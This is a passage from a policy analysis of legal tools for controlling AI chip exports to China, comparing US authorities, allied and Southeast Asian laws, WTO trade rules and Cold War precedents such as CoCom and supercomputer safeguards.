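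For chip enforcement, the bigger loss may be bargaining power over partner states. A president can still threaten a country that tolerates chip smuggling, but can no longer use IEEPA to impose a tariff of any size overnight. In April 2025, Trump used it to raise one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and to 125 percent the next day. The other tariff laws are slower or more limited. One allows a tariff of at most 15 percent for up to 150 days, and others require an investigation first.

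An unlawful emergency measure can have large effects before a court ends it. The lower courts that ruled against the tariffs paused their own decisions, so the government could keep collecting the money until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But judges blocked the TikTok and WeChat orders within months.

### Fast tools under permanent law

BIS has four main ways to act quickly under ECRA. They differ mostly in how many companies they bind.

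| Tool | Trigger | Speed | Duration | Who must comply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule without prior comment | BIS decides that the controls need to change | Same day or a few days | Until BIS changes it | Everyone who deals in the items | Usually comments after it takes effect |
| Letter to one company | BIS sees a risk of a prohibited use or user | On receipt | Until BIS withdraws it | The company that receives it | A license application or a request to BIS |
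| Entity List addition | Specific facts suggest activity against US security or foreign policy | A committee vote within 30 days of a proposal, then publication | Until the committee removes the entry | Anyone supplying the listed organization | A petition to the same committee |
| Temporary denial order | BIS finds that a violation is imminent | Same day, without hearing the company | Up to 180 days, renewable | The named company and anyone dealing with it in US-controlled goods | An appeal inside the Commerce Department |

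The Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security put chip rules into force before it receives any comments. By law, the president must still notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance of any change to the regulations and explain the reasons, but the committees cannot veto the change. Rules suit threats that involve many sellers or a whole class of chips, but officials have to define that class in public, and chip designers can then build products just outside it.

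**Letters to one company.** BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports, even if the published rules do not require one. ECRA expressly provides for these notices, which lawyers often call "is informed" letters because the license requirement begins when BIS informs the company.

On August 26, 2022, US officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license, effective immediately, to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed the order five days later and warned that it put about $400 million of expected quarterly sales at risk. The letter took effect six weeks before BIS published its first general chip rules on October 7.

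In April 2025 BIS used the same method against Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay below the 2023 thresholds. The chip's total processing performance is about 2,370, roughly half the main threshold of 4,800, but its fast memory makes it useful for running AI models. Officials told Nvidia on April 9 that the H20 needed a license, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Three months later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. BIS could change its policy this quickly because neither step required it to rewrite a published rule.

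Letters work unusually well for AI chips because so few companies design them. A letter to Nvidia and another to AMD can stop most new supply of a particular type. But a letter does not bind a distributor in Singapore that already has the chips, unless BIS sends the distributor one too. BIS does not normally publish these letters, so a partner government asked to enforce a restriction may not know its terms. The public learned of both orders because Nvidia had to tell its investors.

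Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which organizations to add to the Entity List. A majority can add an organization, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company listed. A listing usually means a license is required for everything under BIS's jurisdiction, including basic goods that otherwise don't need one.

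Judges rarely intervene in BIS's decisions. Because ECRA excludes ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company generally has to argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to list it over human rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing while the case continued.

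**Temporary denial orders** go further than an Entity List entry because they stop the named company from taking part in US-controlled exports as a seller, buyer or broker. BIS can issue them without first proving a past violation. In 2022 it used them against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines, which needed a steady supply of American aircraft parts. A chip reseller may need nothing more from American suppliers once it has its servers, so an order may harm it less.

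Denial orders can also help investigators obtain evidence. Harris and Bialos reported that companies under such an order had often given the Commerce Department the information it wanted. That could be useful against a foreign distributor whose records US officials cannot seize. Harris and Bialos had been unsure whether IEEPA authorized denial orders, but Congress removed that doubt for the present controls by naming the orders in ECRA.

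### Chips designed in one country and made in another

All these tools apply only if the chip is "subject to" US export regulations. A server shipped from California clearly is. For a chip made abroad, BIS usually relies on the foreign direct product rule to establish jurisdiction.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. BIS's rule for advanced chips looks at three things:

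1. How the factory makes the chip. If it uses certain US technology or software, or equipment derived from them, the chip counts as their "direct product". Nearly all advanced chip factories use such equipment.
2. What the chip can do. It must meet the performance thresholds on the control list.
3. Where the chip is going and who will receive it. China is a covered destination, and so is a data center elsewhere if its parent company is Chinese.

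If the chip meets all three conditions, the Taiwanese factory needs a US license to ship it to Shenzhen. If a British company had the same factory make the same chip for its own data center in London, the factory would normally not need a license. BIS applies stricter versions of the rule to certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, whose version has covered far less powerful chips since 2020. BIS exempts some exports from aligned states that have similar controls.

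The rule gives the United States a legal claim over the Taiwanese factory's sale, but officials still have to enforce it. They can usually do so from Washington in TSMC's case, because the company relies on US technology and has plants and customers in the United States. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. That one letter could control a whole category of foreign-made chips because TSMC made so many of them.

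Even TSMC can apply the rule only to the customers it knows about. If a front company orders the chips and hides the real buyer, TSMC may ship them without realizing that it needs a license.

Small resellers are harder to penalize. If a Malaysian company that re-exports servers to China has no American assets, US officials need Malaysia's help to collect a fine from it. Prosecutors can charge its director, but they cannot put him on trial unless he travels somewhere that will arrest and extradite him. Other governments may also object to the US claiming authority over sales between foreign companies. In ECRA, Congress gave the president jurisdiction over foreign re-exports and, in the same section, told him to seek other governments' cooperation on compatible controls.

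## What can other governments do under their own laws and under international law?

Most of the governments whose help the United States wants can already require a permit before AI chips leave their territory. They have weaker powers over named buyers and over goods that are already abroad, and several do not use the powers they have against ordinary commercial sales to China. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid most export restrictions, but with a security exception whose limits WTO judges have rarely been able to enforce.

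### How allied powers compare with US powers

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, surveys the export control laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It compares controls on listed goods, named recipients, particular uses, and services provided by a state's own companies and citizens.

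Allied governments mostly copy their lists of controlled goods from lists that groups of states have agreed on, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Every Wassenaar member, including Russia, must consent to a new entry. The list covers very fast computers, but rates them by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI. A government that wants to control AI chips specifically therefore has to list them itself.

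All the allies in the survey can control goods that no multilateral list covers. The Netherlands and Japan did so in 2023, using existing laws to control chipmaking machines. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers cannot by itself explain why allied controls are weaker than American ones. Allies also differ in how willing they are to act and how many officials they have to enforce the rules.

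The allies have fewer tools against particular buyers. The EU and its member states have nothing like the Entity List and must use sanctions law to block sales to a named company. Japan's list of foreign organizations covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Soon after the US chip rules of January 2025, CSIS wrote that no ally had publicly listed Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had. Taiwan has since restricted exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

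No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. CSIS gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, where the restrictions did not apply. A company could likewise avoid a purely territorial control on AI servers by assembling them in another country. Moving production of the chips themselves would be harder, because an advanced chip factory takes years to build.

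### The European Union, Japan and South Korea

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a common list of controlled goods and a "catch-all" for unlisted ones. The catch-all requires a license if the authorities tell the exporter that an item may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. The catch-all would rarely stop a sale to an ordinary Chinese cloud company, because officials would need some sign of a weapons or military use.

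Article 9 of the regulation is more useful for AI chips because it lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 then lets other member states use that listing to require a license for a particular export. If the Netherlands listed AI chips, for example, Germany could require a license for a suspicious sale by telling the exporter that the chips might threaten public security. But Germany would have to do this case by case, and the EU cannot make it do so. Each member state also sets its own penalties. In Germany, an unlicensed export can lead to up to five years in prison.

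Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The cabinet and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) can change the control lists by order, without amending the Act. In May 2025 they added integrated circuits with high memory bandwidth and required a license to export them to any destination, according to *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing* (Hamamoto 2026). Total processing performance, a measure used in the US list, leaves out memory bandwidth, so the two countries' lists may treat the same chip differently.

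Japan also widened its catch-all controls for conventional weapons in October 2025, after Japanese parts were found in Russian arms. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) lists integrated circuits among the goods covered. An exporter must apply for a license if it confirms that the goods will go into weapons, or if the buyer's background suggests they might. METI can also require a license for an unlisted item going to one of 27 trusted countries, which could help it stop diversion through an ally. Violations carry up to seven years in prison, or ten if they involve weapons of mass destruction.

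South Korea requires permits to export listed strategic goods, and unlisted ones if the exporter knows or suspects a weapons-related use. An exporter who intends to spread weapons faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of five times the goods' value. Other unlicensed exports carry up to five years in prison or a fine of three times the value. Fines tied to value suit AI chips because a fixed fine that would ruin a small trader may be trivial compared with the value of a large server order.

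South Korea has also used a separate law on industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even when the government saw no link to weapons. That law can protect South Korean memory makers' secrets, but it does little to stop traders from reselling finished servers. Since December 2024, the US foreign direct product rule has covered some high-bandwidth memory shipped from South Korean factories. CSIS notes that the United States may exempt South Korea if it adopts equivalent controls, which would let Seoul make licensing decisions itself.

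### Taiwan's planned offense

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but sending them to China without permission is not in itself a crime under Taiwanese law. The government created much of this gap deliberately. In 2012 it planned to remove criminal liability for exporting controlled high-tech goods to China, except for 12 types of chipmaking equipment (Shih, 2012, *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*). Those 12 types were still the only goods on the controlled list for China in November 2026, Taiwan's public broadcaster reported (王 and 許, 2026, *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*).

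Taiwan also has its own entity list of more than 11,660 organizations and people, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？*. Exporters need approval to send controlled goods to anyone on it. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) describes a researcher's proposal to check US listings from before 2022 for names that Taiwan has missed, without copying every US decision. A list of names does little against a new shell company, so Taiwan also needs a rule that covers the chips themselves.

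The Ministry of Economic Affairs plans to write that rule under existing law. Economic affairs minister Kung Ming-hsin said in October 2026 that the ministry would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to the controlled list, partly because of commitments in this year's trade agreement with the United States. Once the change takes effect, shipping these products to China will be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. Kung gave no start date, The Straits Times reported in *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. The Act's penalties are up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $95,000), according to Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework*.

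Some legislators want to put the chip controls into the Act. Their bill would raise the maximum sentence to ten years and set fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, as 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？* reports. The bill would also expressly cover shipments that reach China through third countries or territories, and let the state confiscate the proceeds. The ministry has said it respects the legislators' initiative while it prepares its own measures.

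At a legislative hearing on November 2, the law professor 林勤富 said that Taiwan's control list has no counterpart to US entry 3A090, which covers AI chips. He argued that the ministry could close this gap by publishing a wider list, without adding an article to the law. A new list would be quicker than a new law, and officials could update it as chips change. But the ministry cannot raise the statutory penalties by publishing a list, and 林勤富 thought the fines were too low. 呂 reports in *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體* that he wanted fines based on the value of the goods, because the buyer in one smuggling case had ordered about $2.5 billion of servers.

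The current maximum fine is less than the launch price of three H100s, and even the bill's maximum would buy only about nine. Most of the deterrence would therefore come from prison and confiscation.

The ministry also wants to bring Taiwan's rules into line with the US foreign direct product rule, control technology that exporters send electronically, and restrict exports for national security reasons as well as to prevent the spread of weapons. Those changes would give Taiwan some of the powers that CSIS found missing. The economist 劉孟俊 doubts that Taiwan could fully enforce the chip controls, because companies spread their production over many countries.

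### Malaysia's permit

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting powerful US-origin AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit. The requirement took effect the same day because it relied on an existing catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) presents this as a way to close regulatory gaps while the government considers adding the chips to its permanent list.

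The legal text is narrower than the announcement. Under MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), an exporter must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if it knows or reasonably suspects that the chips will support a "restricted activity". The Act defines that as work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work. A trader selling servers to a Chinese video company could therefore argue that the requirement does not apply. In its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, MITI nevertheless asks exporters to submit an assessment form for every chip that meets the technical specification, and says officials will then decide whether a permit is necessary. It is unclear how a court would resolve the difference.

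The technical specification copies the US performance thresholds. The directive also requires permit applicants to attach a re-export license from the country of origin. Malaysian officials can therefore turn down an exporter who lacks US approval without interpreting US law. A smuggler who ignores the requirement commits a Malaysian offense, which Malaysian police can investigate and courts can punish.

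The penalties are much heavier than Taiwan's. A person who knowingly fails to notify the ministry faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.5 million), or both. A company can be liable for 20 million ringgit. The maximum penalties are half as large if the person acted without knowledge. The rules also apply in free trade zones, where goods often pass through without ordinary customs formalities.

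Malaysia has trouble detecting violations because it controls chips only when they leave the country. *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, in The Straits Times, reports that Malaysia requires no import license for them. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on December 1, 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Without import records, customs officers cannot tell which companies should still have chips on their premises. A permit system that relies on exporters to come forward will mostly catch careless companies and those whose shipments officers happen to open.

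Malaysia is also partly applying the US Entity List, although it has not adopted the list as law. In November 2026 it promised to tell data center operators not to host or serve companies that the United States had just blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government can issue such an instruction quickly, but an operator that ignored it might not be breaking any Malaysian law.

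### Singapore's refusal to enforce US rules

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows the multilateral lists and has a catch-all for weapons of mass destruction, but it does not incorporate restrictions that another country has adopted alone. "We do not enforce America's export controls", Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24, 2026. He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around those controls, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

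In practice, Singapore prosecutes suspected chip smugglers for making false statements. A buyer who falsely tells a server maker that the servers will stay in Singapore may commit fraud, and prosecutors have charged suspected smugglers on this basis. A trader who misstates a shipment's destination may also break customs law. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with two years for a first offense under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, although that Act also allows fines of three times the goods' value.

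Prosecutors in Singapore could bring a fraud charge even over the many servers that companies buy through the country but ship directly elsewhere, as long as the deception took place in Singapore. But they would have to prove what the buyer told the seller and what the buyer intended, and much of that evidence may be abroad. Digital minister Josephine Teo said Singapore had received very little information from the US server maker Supermicro in one investigation, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. If a seller knows the true destination and ships anyway, there may be no fraud.

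Singapore can still let US officials carry out inspections on its territory. It helped the Bureau of Industry and Security inspect goods and documents at the cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025, and Wong has offered to facilitate further checks, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He also wants to work out a way for the United States to do its own enforcement. That would give US officials access they cannot legally take for themselves, without Singapore adopting a foreign blacklist.

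The table compares the triggers and penalties. Its last column concerns a sale to a civilian Chinese company with no known military links.

| Government | What triggers the control | Maximum prison term | Does it stop an ordinary sale to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member states | A listed item, or weapons-related or military use | Varies; five years in Germany | Only if an EU or national list covers the chip |
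| Japan | A listed item, or a weapons-related use or user | Seven years, or ten for weapons of mass destruction | Only if the chip meets the listed specification |
| South Korea | A listed item, or weapons-related use | Seven years | Only if the list covers the chip |
| Taiwan, at present | Controlled goods for a listed organization, or 12 types of equipment for China | Five years | Generally no |
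| Taiwan, as planned | An AI server or advanced chip going to China | Five years, or ten under the bill | Yes, without a permit |
| Malaysia | A chip above the threshold that the exporter knows or suspects is for a restricted activity | Ten years | Doubtful under the directive; yes under the ministry's announcement |
| Singapore | A listed item or weapons-related use; separately, fraud | Two years for a first export offense, 20 for fraud | Generally no, unless someone lied |

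### The Dutch emergency order against Nexperia

All these controls rest on ordinary export or criminal law. In 2025 the Netherlands used an emergency power against a chip company, Nexperia, although the case did not concern AI chips. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that often cost a few cents each and are used in nearly every car.

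On September 30, 2025, Dutch economic affairs minister Vincent Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The Act lets the government give a company orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency, even if no shortage has started. Karremans argued that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was managing the company badly and moving technology and production capacity out of Europe, which could leave Europe without Nexperia's parts in a crisis.

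For up to a year, the order required Nexperia to get the minister's consent before moving assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, and allowed him to block or reverse the company's decisions. It did not nationalize Nexperia or stop production. In a separate case brought by other Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares under independent management.

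China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory and its subcontractors. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its output to China for packaging, so carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow civilian exports again in November, after talks with the United States and the Netherlands, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The court's measures remained in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

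The minister could take control of major decisions in Nijmegen overnight, but he had no power over the Chinese factory that the same products depended on. China could not retaliate in quite the same way over Nvidia's chips, which go through advanced packaging mostly in Taiwan, but it could restrict other supplies, such as rare earth metals. At the hearing in Taipei, the economist 王國臣 played down that threat, arguing that Chinese provinces also need to export the metals to support their own industries.

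The Goods Availability Act would also be an awkward basis for AI chip controls. It lets a minister keep goods available at home, so an order meant mainly to keep chips from a buyer in China would be hard to justify.

### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main WTO treaty on trade in goods. Article XI prohibits members from restricting exports by means other than duties, taxes or charges, and it mentions export licenses. A rule that bars unlicensed exports of AI chips to China therefore needs to fall under one of GATT's exceptions.

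Governments usually rely on Article XXI, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall into one of several categories, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government alone decides whether the exception applies, but WTO dispute panels have disagreed.

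The first panel to interpret the exception ruled in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. A government could largely define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to plausibly protect those interests. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the test, so Russia won.

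The United States lost on the same question in *US – Origin Marking* in 2022. In 2020 it had required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China", citing China's suppression of freedoms there. The panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns but found no emergency, which it took to mean a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. It noted that the two sides had continued to cooperate and trade in many areas.

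That reasoning could make the chip controls harder to defend. The United States and China trade heavily and negotiate over the controls themselves, so a near-breakdown in relations is hard to show. The category for goods that supply a military establishment may fit better, since the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the controls by citing the military uses of AI. But the controls also stop sales to companies with no known connection to the Chinese armed forces, and China could argue that the category doesn't cover those sales.

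No WTO panel has ruled on the US chip controls. China challenged them in December 2022 by requesting consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO case (DS615). The United States replied that national security matters were not suitable for WTO dispute settlement. The case appears never to have moved past consultations.

Even a Chinese victory at the WTO would probably have little direct effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did this in January 2023 after losing the Hong Kong case.

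Some partner states are more exposed to WTO challenges than the United States. China, the EU, Japan and Singapore, among others, have joined an arrangement that lets arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them, so China could pursue a binding decision against Japan's chip controls but not against US controls. A partner must also invoke its own security interests, which may be harder for a country on good terms with Beijing. WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) shows that Malaysia justified its AI chip permit, notified in July 2026, by citing the security exception in Article XXI, a separate exception for protecting human life or health, and a UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction. That justification suits a permit aimed at such weapons, but would be weaker for a general ban on AI chip sales to China.

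### The objection to extraterritorial controls

States broadly accept that a government may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. US chip controls go further, because they can apply even when neither party to a sale is American. Under the November 2026 rule, a Singaporean company needs a US license to resell covered products to another company inside Singapore, as The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* explains. Critics object that goods have no nationality, and that Singapore should decide which sales are legal in Singapore. Companies may also face contradictory orders if China penalizes those that comply with US restrictions.

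European governments made the same objection in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan extended US export controls to foreign companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told companies on their territory to fulfill their contracts. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods, ruling that the US ban did not excuse it. American subsidiaries in Europe therefore faced conflicting orders from the United States and their host countries. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

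Defenders of the US controls argue that the American technology in the chips justifies them. In their view, a buyer that wants an Nvidia server can accept the conditions attached to it or buy something else, and a company that uses American equipment in its factory knows that restrictions come with it. They also argue that territorial rules are too easy to evade, as Japan's experience with chipmaking chemicals suggests. China objects to the US rules but, according to CSIS, has given itself similar powers over foreign transactions.

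The argument from consent is strong for a company that buys directly from Nvidia under a contract that states the conditions. It is weaker for someone who buys a used server from a bankrupt data center and never agreed to those conditions. The buyer's consent also does not oblige the host government to help, since that government was not a party to the sale.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1, 2026, that Malaysia would accept US conditions on where American companies may export the chips they make in the country. It would not accept conditions that stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

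## How have states coordinated controls without a treaty?

The United States and its allies have coordinated controls on advanced technology since 1949 without a treaty. Their officials agree in private what to restrict, and each government then applies the restrictions under its own law. No court enforces these understandings, but if a government breaks one, its partners may protest or shut its companies out of their markets.

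### CoCom's lists and vetoes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted Western sales to the Soviet Union, its allies and China during the Cold War. The United States, Britain and France led the talks that created it in 1949, and it eventually included Japan and most members of NATO. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written founding agreement ever existed. Informality and secrecy may have helped keep members in, because publicity could have forced some to withdraw over domestic opposition or conflicts with their own laws.

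CoCom had separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial goods. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and then shrank to 149 by 1976.

A French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet factory applied to the French government, which could refuse or take the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Any member could block the sale by objecting. If every member agreed to an exception, France issued the license and was responsible for enforcing its terms. CoCom had no enforcement powers, and a CIA paper noted that its decisions did not bind members under international law.

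Members approved 1,035 exceptions in 1978, 500 of them for American exporters. Many foreigners suspected the United States of using the process to get into communist markets first. A US expert panel investigated in the mid-1980s and found no evidence of this, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*.

CoCom was weaker at preventing re-exports. When a member licensed a sale to another Western country, it could ask that country's government for a certificate, which usually promised that the goods would not go on to the Soviet bloc. It could later ask for confirmation that the goods had arrived. But members jointly requested these documents from only a handful of non-member countries, and few members sent officials to check on buyers. The panel called the monitoring of exports to non-member countries the weakest link in the system.

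US aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe totaled $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, but it never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. After that, CoCom depended mainly on a shared fear of the Soviet military and on members having little to lose. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 percent of their total trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China.

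### Side agreements with neutral countries

Switzerland, Sweden and Austria stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality, but Switzerland and Sweden made some of the same goods as its members. In the 1980s the United States negotiated with such countries one at a time. It wanted them to stop re-exports of CoCom goods to the Soviet bloc, control their own equivalent goods, monitor any sales they allowed, and help with enforcement.

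The European neutrals agreed to much less. They protected selected goods from CoCom countries but usually did not restrict their own products. In return, the United States could offer easier licensing. Under its export law, countries with controls equivalent to CoCom's were to get the same licensing terms as members.

A CoCom subcommittee also reviewed about 20 countries outside CoCom. It listed Singapore and Malaysia among those that did not share CoCom's aims and had few or no controls.

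### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines despite a CoCom ban. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied the control systems. A shipyard in Leningrad used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Toshiba Machine had refused such requests until it learned that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. France later argued that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway. Toshiba Machine got its Japanese export license by describing its machines as a simpler model. CoCom learned the truth only in 1985, when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to it.

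Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. A Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan also raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five.

In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred both parent companies from most US government contracts for the same period. CoCom could not punish anyone, but Toshiba sold far more to Americans than to the Soviet Union, so it could not ignore the threat of losing that business. A small trader with no sales in the United States would have had much less to fear from such penalties.

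Historians still disagree about how well CoCom worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it worked for practical purposes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* is more skeptical, and cites a US Defense Department estimate that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. The Soviet Union still fell behind, but that may have been due less to CoCom than to its planned economy, which was bad at copying and spreading the technology it obtained.

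### Supercomputers in the 1980s

Supercomputers could help design nuclear weapons and detect submarines. CoCom's rules kept supercomputers out of the Soviet bloc, but a Soviet scientist could still use one while visiting a Western university. In March 1984, US officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers.

The two governments agreed to attach a condition to every foreign sale, barring access by citizens of countries embargoed by CoCom. They kept the arrangement secret, and West Germany joined it, according to declassified US State Department papers titled *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985).

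Japan soon applied the restriction more strictly than the United States did. It refused about three dozen visa applications, while American universities and laboratories had no equivalent rule. US officials warned in August 1985 that it would be hard to keep Japan and West Germany in the arrangement unless the US government at least closed its own computers to the same visitors. The National Science Foundation, which funded university computing centers, objected that there were too many remote terminals to secure.

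### The Cray sale to India

India wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon, but it bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Washington initially wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and by December 1986 US negotiators had reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Because India had also shown interest in a Japanese model, the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing for the sale, but Washington soon complained that Japan was not following them.

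In October 1987, after being refused the two-processor U.S. computer it had wanted, India accepted a less powerful single-processor model, the XMP-14, for about $20 million. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India signed one agreement on that sale and another setting guidelines for future sales. The Indian minister K. Natwar Singh told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that the XMP-14's processor was identical to those in the two-processor model. NCMRWF, the government weather center that received the computer, inaugurated it on March 25, 1989.

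The safeguards restricted the computer's location, users and uses. It stayed at the weather center in New Delhi, under direct US security until 1994, and the United States forbade its use for space and nuclear research, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996). An Indian newspaper reported in 1992 that Indian engineers who wanted to run calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles were turned away, and Cray cited the report as proof that the safeguards worked.

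India agreed to buy a second Cray supercomputer, for a research institute in Bangalore, but withdrew in December 1992 after US officials had spent two years arguing over safeguards. The finished $10 million machine sat unwanted on a factory floor in Wisconsin (Auerbach 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*).

By then India had spent about the same amount on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, widely available computers. The latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and a Param cost about $350,000. India sold some abroad, including two to Russian institutes. But buyers had to adapt their own programs to the Param, and in 1996 the weather center was reportedly planning to buy another Cray.

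### Why the supercomputer safeguards don't fit most AI chips

Johnston (1998) argues in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that supercomputer controls worked until the mid to late 1980s because the machines were large, few and dependent on long support from their makers. In August 1985 there were only 109 American supercomputers, not counting the Defense Department's, and 44 of them were abroad. Officials could keep a file on each machine and negotiate separately over who could enter the room that housed it.

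By the end of 2025, companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, more than 180,000 for each of those 109 machines. Most AI chips also need far less support from their makers than Crays did.

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on safeguards for supercomputers going to countries of concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists constant monitoring by security staff, software inspections, audits, and limits on users and types of program. A government could apply similar safeguards to large AI data centers, since 20 million H100s would fill only 2,000 sites if each held 10,000. But the cost would be hard to justify at a site with 100 chips, and a smuggler would not report the site in the first place.

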